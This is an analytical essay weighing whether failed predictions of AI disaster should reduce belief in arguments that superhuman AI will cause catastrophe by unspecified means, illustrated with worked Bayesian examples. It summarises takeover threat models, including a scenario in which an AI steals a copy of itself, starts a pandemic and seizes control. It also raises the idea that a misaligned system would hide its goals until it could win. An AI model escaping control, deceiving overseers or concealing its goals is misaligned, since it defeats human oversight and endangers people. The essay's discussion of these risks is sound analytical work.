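# Whether Missed Predictions of AI Failure Weaken Arguments for Catastrophe by Unknown Routes

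## The two arguments in dispute

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a sufficiently advanced AI system will probably cause a catastrophe, perhaps the death of everyone on Earth, though nobody can say how. This is called the unknown-route argument here. Critics reply with the false-alarm argument, which is that people have predicted AI disasters before, often vividly, the disasters did not come, and arguments of this sort therefore deserve less belief. Whether that reply works depends on what people predicted and on how much a failed prediction should reduce belief in a different claim.

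The dispute is old, but it intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within ten years. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) objected that such claims were "nothing new". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, asked how exactly AI would kill everyone, found no answer in what Coxon had written, and then listed earlier warnings from the industry that had not come true. The lack of a mechanism and the failed warnings are separate objections, because a person may or may not be able to name a mechanism, whatever their record of past predictions.

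### Superhuman AI, misuse and misalignment

Superhuman AI outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and research. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The best-known recent statement of the unknown-route argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a further stage, when a system is smarter than all of humanity combined. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) points out that they are not worried about any system that existed when they wrote it.

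Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers did not intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates the two with a thought experiment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears somewhere in the world around 2027. One worry is what that country wants and whether it could dominate everyone else. If it instead wants nothing in particular and follows instructions, like a nation of mercenaries, the worry is who hires them. The capability is the same in both versions, but the danger comes from the system's goals in the first and from its users' goals in the second.

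"Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply feelings. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in the sense that it keeps steering the game towards a win whatever its opponent does.

### The unknown-route argument

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems will probably pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Systems that capable could get their way against human resistance, and getting their way would be catastrophic for people.
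4. So catastrophe is likely, by means that nobody can specify in advance.

The fullest short defence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs. To support the claim that people will build such systems, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) relies on past cases in which computers quickly went from hopeless to unbeatable. In Go, programs took about a year to go from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Company leaders make similar claims about AI as a whole. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if the present trend continues, which he grants is not certain. The premise doesn't specify a date, and the argument doesn't require one.

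The case for unintended goals starts from how engineers make these systems. They set up billions of numbers and let an automatic procedure adjust them until the system performs well in training, rather than writing the behaviour themselves. Nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the system will do in a new situation. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures who like sweet and fatty food. That liking once led people to good nutrition, but it stopped doing so when they invented junk food. Kraus thinks the comparison is weak because engineers can pause training, inspect the results and add clever tests, while nobody could do this with evolution.

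The third premise joins two claims that MIRI treats separately, one about motive and one about ability. On motive, MIRI argues that energy, materials and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, and that humans use up the first two and might interfere by switching the system off or building a rival. On ability, it points to machines' speed of thought and expects them to have a technological advantage like that of a modern army over a medieval one. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power, since people could tighten laboratory security, use cheaper AI systems to monitor the smarter ones, and call on the many other capable systems likely to exist by then. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) goes further, writing that even if we grant the motive and the superintelligence, someone still has to explain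 how they would lead to the annihilation of the whole species, and that he has never seen anyone do this well.

MIRI replies that nobody can predict the route to catastrophe, and that this is no comfort. Being unable to predict a lottery draw does not give someone an even chance of winning, and MIRI holds that most of the tickets humanity could draw are losing ones. Its argument is that many different routes lead to catastrophe. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) calls this kind of argument "disjunctive", meaning that its conclusion holds if any one of several things happens, whereas the conclusion of a conjunctive argument holds only if all of them do.

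The unknown-route argument needs only one route to succeed, but all three of its premises must hold. A reader who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it, arrives at 73% for the conclusion; at 70% each, the result is 34%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% unless governments step in, which requires an average of about 97% for each premise. A critic can therefore weaken the argument considerably by disputing the premises, without disputing any of the routes.

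The unknown-route argument is easy to confuse with a story used to illustrate it and with a weaker argument. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on the story, in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. This is a named scenario, meaning a specific description of how an AI system could cause harm, and it is not one of the argument's premises. Kraus finds much of the story implausible because hardly anyone in it tests Sable or suspects it. He may well be right, but the three premises don't depend on the story. Amodei prefers the weaker argument. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably destroy humanity, but says that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability make a plausible recipe for disaster, for which "we don't need a specific narrow story". He concludes that catastrophe could happen, while the unknown-route argument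 requires it to be probable.

### The false-alarm argument

1. People vividly predicted AI disasters.
2. Those disasters did not happen.
3. When predictions like these fail, other arguments from the same people, or of the same kind, deserve less belief than they would otherwise get.
4. The unknown-route argument comes from those people or is of that kind.
5. So the unknown-route argument deserves less belief.

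Critics seldom state the argument this fully, and the words "from the same people, or of the same kind" cover two rather different attacks. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), quotes the writer Casey Mock, who attacks the source by calling the forecasts of the "doomer community" wrong "nearly without exception". Mock's main example, though, is that people who warned about uncontrollable AI did not foresee what the United States government would do once they had persuaded it that the technology mattered. This may be a real failure of foresight, but it is not a case of a predicted AI disaster failing to occur, so it does not support the first two premises.

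Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, attacks predictions of catastrophe in general. He lists failed or overblown forecasts about nuclear war, famine, the loss of species and the end of oil, and concludes that readers should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". None of his cases involves AI, so his version replaces the first premise with a broader one about doomsayers in general, and it depends on whether those cases resemble the case of AI. *Memetic Judo #1* reduces this version to a single step, from "predictions of human extinction have never been correct" to "such claims are dubious", and calls it a valid but weak point. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a long and largely unsympathetic history of such fears, concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge apart from the trend.

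The conclusion of the false-alarm argument is also more modest than people tend to make it sound. It is only that people should believe less strongly in catastrophe than they did. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 85% has accepted the argument in full and is still very frightened.

### Four things a miss might lower

A failed prediction might weaken belief in the named scenario, belief in the general conclusion, trust in the person who gave the warning, or the case for taking precautions. In conversation these often weaken together, but they don't have to. Two warnings from 1932, both of which Palladium reprints, show the difference.

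Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more of the damage than any other force. The same year, T. A. Rickard warned in a history of mining, without naming a weapon, that civilisation might be destroyed by forces it had created and could not control. In the war that followed, bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, but European civilisation survived.

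The Second World War refuted Baldwin's specific scenario, because it was fought with the weapon he had named but did not have the result he predicted. It did much less to weaken the general conclusion that ever more destructive weapons will one day end civilisation, since Rickard had not tied that conclusion to a particular war, and this war had produced the nuclear bomb. Palladium reports that many thinkers were more convinced after 1945 than before, and argues that they were mistaken, because the war killed about the same share of Europe's people as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Even if Palladium is right, the war weakened the general claim far less than Baldwin's. A fair listener would still have trusted Baldwin about which weapons to watch, but not about how bad things would get. The case for air-raid shelters hardly changed, because a war that burns cities is worth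 preparing for whether or not it ends civilisation.

A person could also accept every premise of the unknown-route argument and see that as a reason to delay precautions. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bailey quotes with approval, argues that future AI systems may fail in new ways and that it makes little sense to design controls before anyone knows what those ways are. Kraus, by contrast, is unpersuaded by much of the argument but thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

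### Degrees of belief and how to revise them

To say how far a miss should lower any of these beliefs, it helps to put numbers on them. A degree of belief is the probability that a person gives to a claim. The odds on the claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. When a new observation comes in, the rule for revising the belief is:

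new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose Anna has lost her keys. She is 80% sure they are somewhere in her house, and otherwise they are at work. If they are in the house, she thinks there is a one-in-four chance they are in the kitchen. She searches the kitchen thoroughly and finds nothing. The chance of finding nothing there was 3/4 if the keys were in the house and 1 if they were at work, so the likelihood ratio is 3/4. Her odds that the keys are in the house therefore fall from 4:1 to 3:1. This lowers her belief that they are in the house only from 80% to 75%, while her belief that they are in the kitchen falls from 20% to zero.

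If she then searches the bedroom, she multiplies again, using a ratio that accounts for what she already knows about the kitchen. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

The rule determines how far a belief moves but not where it starts, and the starting points in this dispute are far apart. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a group of 89 experts and forecasters with good records gave 0.38% for extinction through AI by the end of this century. These estimates cover different events with different deadlines, and MIRI's figure of 90% or more depends on a further condition, so they should not be averaged. If all three parties accepted that the record of missed predictions had a likelihood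 ratio of one half, which would be fairly strong evidence, the 90% would fall to 82%, the 30.5% to 18%, and the 0.38% to 0.19%. They would still disagree nearly as much as before.

The ratio also depends on how someone came by the observation. Scott Alexander makes this point on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in a post about people who argue that AI is safe because an old panic over coffee came to nothing. Anyone who looks for a groundless fear will find one, whether or not AI is dangerous, so a single hand-picked example has a ratio close to 1. Someone who picked tobacco or leaded petrol instead could argue just as easily that AI is dangerous. For the false-alarm argument to carry weight, a critic therefore has to estimate how probable the whole record of misses would be if the unknown-route argument were sound, and how probable if it were not.

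## What counts as a missed prediction

A missed prediction is a claim that a stated harm would probably occur by a stated time, or once AI reached a stated level of capability, when the harm then did not occur. "False alarm" is a looser term, for any warning that no harm follows, whether or not anyone predicted anything. The false-alarm argument needs missed predictions, because a claim loses much from a quiet year only if it made a quiet year unlikely. Yet lists of failed AI predictions tend to mix five kinds of statement:

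1. a dated claim, in which someone states a harm, a deadline and a high probability;
2. a caution that a dangerous threshold lies somewhere ahead and may be near;
3. a regulatory threshold, meaning a size or capability at which developers must do something, such as run safety tests;
4. an illustrative scenario, which is one detailed story of how events could go;
5. a warning that prompts prevention, where people describe what will happen unless someone acts, and then someone acts.

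Only a dated claim can become a missed prediction just because time passes. The other four kinds of statement can also be wrong, but a year without harm isn't enough to show it.

### A search for missed predictions

In early 2025 Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who is herself worried about AI, looked for missed predictions of AI catastrophe. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, had said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and no catastrophe followed. She read several published versions of this charge and found that none cited an actual prediction. An opinion piece in Forbes, for example, relied on calls for action such as the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development and an article by Yudkowsky in Time. She replied that neither gives a date or claims that the AI that existed then was an immediate danger.

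Hastings-Woodhouse then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction that had since turned out false. People sent her a proposed threshold for regulation, complaints about Yudkowsky, the story of GPT-2 (an early language model), and a claim about the website of StopAI, an activist group. None met her standard, but the claim about StopAI came closest. The group had allegedly said that every model above a certain size risked causing sudden extinction, and had later taken the statement down. Many models have since passed that size. She couldn't verify the accusation but found it believable, and she called it the most straightforward example of crying wolf.

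She admits that the sample is weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and her followers mostly share her views, so the people most likely to know of a damning quotation were among the least likely to see it. She also says her standard was high. When readers complained about a popular account that posts alarming material about AI, she granted that her definition might be too pedantic and miss the spirit of the complaint. The published articles are better evidence than the Twitter replies because their writers had good reason to quote a failed prediction if they knew of one, but there are only a handful of these articles.

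State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) describes how the annual review's writers make forecasts they expect to answer for. Each forecast has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, so readers can check it within about a year. Warnings about AI are rarely this specific. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came closer than most in 2023, when he predicted that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Critics have already accused him of crying wolf, though even the early end of his range is still in the future. He also gave dates only for the technology's arrival, so if no machine is smarter than people by 2043, he will have been wrong about the pace of AI, but nobody will have learned whether such machines are dangerous.

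The stated probability matters as much as the deadline. Someone who gives a disaster a 30% chance of happening by 2030 thinks it probably won't happen by then.

### GPT-2 and the logic of cautions

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in a text, and could write a page that often looked human-written. OpenAI held back the full version and published one that was 8% of its size, MIT Technology Review reported that August. People now remember this as the time OpenAI called a model too dangerous to release and nothing happened.

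OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) was milder. It lists four things that malicious people might do with such a system: write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. The post gives no date or probability for any of them, and none comes close to human extinction. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, so it hoped at most to gain time.

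OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and looked for misuse between releases. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) announced that the full model would follow within months unless malicious use or a research partner's findings changed the plan. When OpenAI released the full model, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not found anyone doing it and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

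GPT-2 was a false alarm, at least over those nine months, but OpenAI had urged caution without making a prediction that could be proved wrong. Its defenders can't easily claim that the delay prevented the harm, because the next-largest version had been public since August without visible misuse, and people rated its text almost as credible as the full model's (6.72 out of 10 against 6.91).

Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution* why a harmless outcome does little to refute a warning. A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns him against 250 milligrams, then against 500, but the patient takes both doses and is fine. He decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams, and dies. The doctor never claimed that 250 milligrams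 would kill him, only that some dose might and that nobody knew which.

The drug example works because every drug is toxic at some dose. Alexander contrasts it with a woman who predicts before each election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. That outcome doesn't necessarily become more likely with each election, so if she repeatedly gives it a high chance and it doesn't happen, her listeners should stop trusting her. The two sides disagree partly about whether AI resembles the drug. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. He is surely right, but this shows only that AI becomes dangerous at some point. A critic can agree and still doubt that any level of capability would lead AI to kill everyone.

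### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want to regulate powerful AI need a way to specify which systems the rules cover. A common choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a crude measure of capability, but developers can estimate it in advance.

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers to test models somewhat larger than the biggest then in existence. Alexander describes the objection that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), then about models ten times larger, and both had turned out harmless, so there was no reason to listen to them about the next size up. He answers with the drug example. A simpler answer is that requiring a test is not the same as predicting that it will find something.

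Suppose a safety audit costs $1 million and would prevent an accident costing $10 billion. The audit is worth paying for if the chance of the accident is above 1 in 10,000, so a legislator could vote to require it while expecting almost every model to pass. Some thresholds trigger requirements even lighter than an audit. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, only required developers to register models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the policy proposal Keep the Future Human.

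The hardest case for this defence is a proposal that a correspondent sent to Hastings-Woodhouse. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a report by the policy nonprofit The Future Society, recommended tiers of regulation for the European Union's AI Act. By Hastings-Woodhouse's account, the middle tier covered models from 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations and called for outside audits, strict security and a commitment to pause or withdraw any model that its developer could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Her correspondent added that the group regarded models of this size as a possible threat to human existence if their goals were seriously wrong. Meta's Llama 2 was already above the lower limit and free to download when the report came out.

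Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the limit was a mistake and contributed to the impression of crying wolf, but she insists it was not a failed prediction. She seems right about that, but the proposal is still open to criticism. Having to withdraw a model burdens developers far more than an audit does, so the chance of disaster must be much higher to justify requiring it. Years of harmless models above the limit are therefore some evidence against The Future Society's judgement about where to regulate, even though it never said those models would do harm.

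### AI 2027

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In it, AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent in 2027. If its goals are wrong, it could act against people as early as 2030.

The authors chose the year in the title as roughly the most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode, not as a deadline. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event will have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to the years before 2027, 22% to 2027, 18% to 2028, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2028, and the forecaster thinks there is a 63% chance that 2027 will end without the event.

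Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for about two years, until he moved it to 2028 shortly before publication. Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which AI moves faster than in about four-fifths of the futures they considered possible. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even when a particular one is unlikely.

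Journalists often misreported these forecasts. Inc ran a headline saying that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reply that they were never confident of that year, and that several newspapers exaggerated how much their views had changed by comparing their old mode with newer medians. They also concede that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. Readers could be expected to take the year in the title *AI 2027* for a forecast.

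The same post records statements by Kokotajlo that look much more like dated claims. In November 2020 he gave "something like 50%" to humanity passing a point of no return by 2030. In February 2024 he gave even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work, within about three years. Neither deadline has passed. Because he gave each outcome only about even odds, a miss would count against him less than if he had been confident. The 2024 statement is again about the technology rather than a harm.

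*AI 2027* is detailed enough to check before 2027 arrives. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the things it could measure were moving at about 65% of the story's pace. The predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. It also recorded clear misses. China had not consolidated its AI projects as it does in the story, and a survey measure of public attention to AI, which the update calls the biggest error, had not risen.

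The authors graded their own predictions, and the results depend on their choices. In February, averaging over single predictions instead of over categories would have given 75%. The August figure leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the shortfall on SWE-bench. The larger limitation is that the numbers measure only speed. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post observed that, unlike revenue, the story's claims about whether an AI has the goals its makers intended cannot be graded until something goes properly wrong. At 75% of the story's pace, its milestone for automated programming would arrive in mid-2027. If the rest also comes a year or two late, the delay will be good evidence about the authors' sense of timing but very little evidence about whether the danger in the story is real.

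### The Y2K repairs

Sometimes people prevent a predicted harm because they believed the warning. For decades programmers had stored years as two digits, which left many computers unable to tell 2000 from 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. By then, programmers had been working on the problem for more than a decade, governments had spent billions, and a United Nations centre had tracked how ready each country was. No disaster followed, and "Y2K" became a byword for groundless panic.

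People made two different claims about Y2K. Engineers said that systems would fail unless someone repaired them. People did repair them, so the quiet new year did not test this claim. Others predicted that civilisation would collapse that night despite the repairs, and this dated prediction was wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that governments had been fairly confident for some time that no disaster was coming, because programmers knew how to fix the fault. No such agreed fix exists for AI with the wrong goals, so she considers Y2K a poor comparison.

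The claim that a disaster was prevented needs evidence, because it is a convenient explanation for any predicted disaster that doesn't happen. For Y2K, one could compare organisations that made the repairs with organisations that didn't. If the unrepaired systems ran just as smoothly, the engineers' warnings were wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse credits the repairs without making that comparison. Anyone who excuses a warning about AI in the same way should be able to name the safeguard and show what happened where it was missing.

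### Claims without a date

Critics reasonably object that if only dated claims can miss, a person who never gives a date can never be wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the two offer no theory that data could falsify. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to predict when the catastrophe will come, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls "either to his credit or a ginormous cop-out", depending on one's perspective. She grants that people have every right to be suspicious of a disaster that can be put off indefinitely.

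The reply is fair, but if Yudkowsky's claim could not have failed by now, it doesn't give critics the record of failure they need. For the same reason, his supporters can't cite its lack of misses as a good track record. The unknown-route argument does have a loose deadline, since it implies catastrophe once people build superhuman AI. Decades of living safely alongside such systems would count heavily against it, but nobody can collect that evidence before taking the risk.

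Hastings-Woodhouse accepts a deadline for her own side. She says that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at most, so by about 2035, it will be fair to conclude that the AI safety community cried wolf. Her concession covers only whether the technology arrives, not what happens afterwards. If such AI arrived in 2030 and everyone were still doing well in 2035, that would count against the unknown-route argument far more than a delay would.

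### Why a list of misses gives no rate

A list of missed predictions does not show how often such predictions fail, even if every miss on it is genuine. Palladium's history opens with nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, each of which was supposed to ruin civilisation. Suppose a critic extends this list to 20 missed predictions. The failure rate is 100% if people made only those 20, but 5% if they made 400 and the other 380 came true.

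A list of missed predictions excludes the hits. It also tends to leave out unremarkable warnings, such as an engineer's report that led to a routine repair, because nobody remembers them. To calculate the rate of misses, someone has to write down every prediction before knowing the outcome, then grade them all. The 2026 State of AI Report did this for ten forecasts from the year before and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. A reader who saw only the three misses would underestimate the forecasters' accuracy. The report's writers grade their own forecasts, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

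Undecided predictions also make it harder to calculate a miss rate. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The miss rate so far is one in eight if the four undecided predictions are counted and one in four if they are left out. The clear miss, that freely available models would become less important, was not a prediction of disaster.

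Nobody appears to have done this for technology scares. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum called for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe to society. The dataset would record, among other things, whether several people who worked on the technology thought it was dangerous, and whether their claims could have survived scrutiny at the time. The post described the work as worth up to $20,000, with a target of about two months to finish it. No such dataset seems to have appeared since. Hastings-Woodhouse examined five earlier scares, from railways to nuclear power, but she chose well-known examples and did not claim to be exhaustive.

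## How far a miss should move a belief

Nobody knows how often predictions of AI disaster fail, but it is still possible to work out how much a single miss should count. Suppose a campaigner who expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe predicts that an AI system will cut off a whole country's electricity by the end of 2025. The year ends and the lights are still on. The campaigner was wrong about the blackout, but how far should a listener now lower their belief in the general conclusion, that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe? That depends on two estimates:

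- *h* is the chance that the named failure would have appeared by now if the general conclusion is true;
- *b* is the chance that it would have appeared by now if the general conclusion is false.

A predicted failure usually has some chance of happening even if the belief behind the prediction is false. For example, criminals or careless engineers could black out a country with AI even if superhuman AI would turn out to be harmless.

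What the listener has observed is the absence of a blackout. The probability of that is 1 − *h* if the general conclusion is true and 1 − *b* if it is false, so the rule for revising odds becomes:

new odds = old odds × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *b*)

In Anna's search for her keys, *h* was 0.25 and *b* was 0, which gives the same ratio of 3/4 as before.

### One quiet year, two listeners

Ben and Carla both hear the campaigner and give the general conclusion a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. Ben thinks that only superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe and that the systems of 2025 are too weak to do much damage. He puts *h* at 5% and *b* at 2%. When the year ends without the predicted event, he multiplies his odds by 0.95/0.98, and his belief falls from 30% to 29.4%.

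Carla expects a catastrophe for a different reason. She thinks AI systems are likely to turn on their operators as soon as they control anything important, and that some already have such control. She puts *h* at 60% and *b* at 10%. A miss multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.9, so her belief falls from 30% to 16%.

Neither Ben nor Carla has made a mistake. Ben's belief falls only a little because nothing in his reasons for worrying led him to expect a blackout so early. The lack of a blackout alone doesn't show that he should come down as far as Carla. A critic would have to argue that his *h* is too low because his own view of AI implied trouble by 2025.

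The formula also limits how much a single miss can lower someone's odds. Since *b* can't be less than zero, the ratio can't be less than 1 − *h*. A miss can therefore halve the odds only if the predicted event had at least an even chance of happening were the general conclusion true.

Several misses can lower a belief further than one can. If Ben heard ten predictions like the first, each with the same *h* and *b*, and all ten failed independently, his belief would fall from 30% to about 24%. But predictions about AI often depend on the same thing. If all ten predicted failures required an AI system that could work unsupervised for weeks, and no such system existed in 2025, the predictions would all have missed for the same reason. In the extreme case, the ten misses count as one, and Ben's belief falls only to 29.4%. A critic's long list of misses can therefore be very weak evidence.

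### What a hit would have shown

If the blackout had happened, Carla would have multiplied her odds by *h*/*b*, which is 6, and her belief would have risen from 30% to 72%. Before the year began, she gave the blackout a 25% chance overall (60% of 30%, plus 10% of 70%). So she had a 25% chance of ending up at 72% and a 75% chance of ending up at 16%. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 18% plus 12%, or 30%, the same as her starting belief.

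The same holds for Ben, though his possible outcomes are more lopsided. A blackout, which he gave only a 2.9% chance, would have raised his belief by 22 percentage points, to 52%. The far more likely outcome, no blackout, would lower it by about two-thirds of a point.

Yudkowsky gave this rule its name in an essay called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Write H for the claim and E for the observation. Then:

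P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is what someone believes beforehand, and the right side is the average of what they will believe afterwards. They are equal because H can be true either with E or without it, and the right side adds the probabilities of those two cases. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the law of total expectation as one of the names mathematicians already had for this rule.

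To illustrate how people break the rule, Yudkowsky cites a 1631 account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. The court took a wicked life as proof of an accused woman's guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. Someone who attended a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, which might have sounded reasonable, but Spee attended many trials and heard both.

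A person who worries about AI can make the same error by treating every accident as a sign of danger and every quiet year as meaningless. If a blackout would have raised their belief, its absence has to lower it, even if only by half a point. They could consistently claim that a quiet year is a bad sign, perhaps because a capable system with the wrong goals would hide those goals until it could win. But that makes *b* larger than *h*, so they would also have to find an accident reassuring, which few people who make the claim seem ready to do.

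The rule applies equally to critics. Suppose a critic says that the lack of a blackout badly damages the case for catastrophe. If a blackout wouldn't have made them much more worried, because they would have blamed it on a few criminals and a badly designed power grid, they think *h* and *b* are about the same and can't use the miss as strong evidence.

### Quiet steps and rising risk

Warnings about AI often come in a series, with a new one for each generation of models. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses how to count a run of such warnings when nothing has happened yet. The example of the doctor with the experimental drug comes from this post, but Alexander uses the war in Ukraine for his calculations.

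Some people feared that Vladimir Putin would use a nuclear weapon if the United States kept sending Ukraine more powerful arms. Ukraine received rocket launchers, then longer-range missiles, then F-16 fighter jets, and Putin did not use one. Commentators concluded that the worriers had been proved wrong. Alexander compares a theory in which each new kind of weapon carries a 2% chance of a nuclear strike with one in which the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds between them should still give the dangerous theory a 48.5% probability after three new weapons and no strike. The probability falls only slightly because the dangerous theory also implied a 94% chance of no strike across all three steps.

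The hazard is the chance that the harm occurs at a given step if it has not occurred before. Alexander's result depends on the hazard being low. With a constant hazard of 20%, three quiet steps would lower the belief substantially, from 50% to 33.9%. But the hazard need not be constant. A drug is more likely to kill at each larger dose, and AI may likewise become more dangerous with each generation. The table compares three theories, each starting at 50% against the alternative that the harm never comes.

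| Hazard at each step, if the theory is true | Belief after three quiet steps | Chance of harm in the next two steps, if the theory is true | Belief after five quiet steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every time | 48.5% | 4% | 47.5% |
| 20% every time | 33.9% | 36% | 24.7% |
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, then 40% | 49.3% | 46% | 34.5% |

Under the rising-hazard theory, the first three steps carry little risk and the next two are very dangerous. Three steps without harm therefore lower confidence in the theory by less than one percentage point. Someone who is still 49.3% sure of it should expect about a 23% chance of harm over the next two steps.

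A person can have reason to become slightly less worried overall but more worried about what comes next. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern in ordinary searches. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a letter is in a desk with ten drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. The first drawer then has a 5% chance of containing it. After nine empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 50% to 9%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 5% to 9%, because only one drawer is left.

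Alexander thinks he once got this wrong. In 2024 he dismissed claims that Joe Biden's mind was failing, partly because similar claims in 2020 and 2022 had looked mistaken after a good debate and a good speech. He had treated the question as settled, even though Biden could have developed dementia in any later year. By his estimate, an old man has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so after two years of not paying attention he should have allowed an 8% chance that things had changed.

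The weakness of the rising-hazard defence is that anyone can draw a curve that stays flat for as long as nothing happens and turns steep just afterwards. If steps four and five in the table also pass without harm, belief in that theory should fall to 34.5%. A believer who instead moves the 10% and the 40% to steps six and seven breaks Yudkowsky's rule, because they would surely have counted harm at step four or five in their favour. Writing the curve down in advance prevents this. Someone who doesn't know where the steep part lies can divide their belief among several curves, and each step without harm will then count against the ones that turned steep too early.

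### Whether a dangerous level must exist

Alexander advises people to start with a steeply rising curve for AI because he thinks AI, like the drug, must become dangerous at some level. Some of his readers objected that this assumes what is in dispute.

The objection is a good one against his advice, but it doesn't affect his arithmetic. The calculation about Ukraine starts with a 50% belief in a theory in which the harm never comes, but it works just as well for a sceptic who starts with only a 10% belief in the rising hazard. After the first three steps pass without harm, the sceptic's belief falls to 9.8%, and they should expect about a 4.5% chance of harm in the next two. So the post shows that a few quiet steps don't refute the danger, but it gives a doubter no reason to start believing in it.

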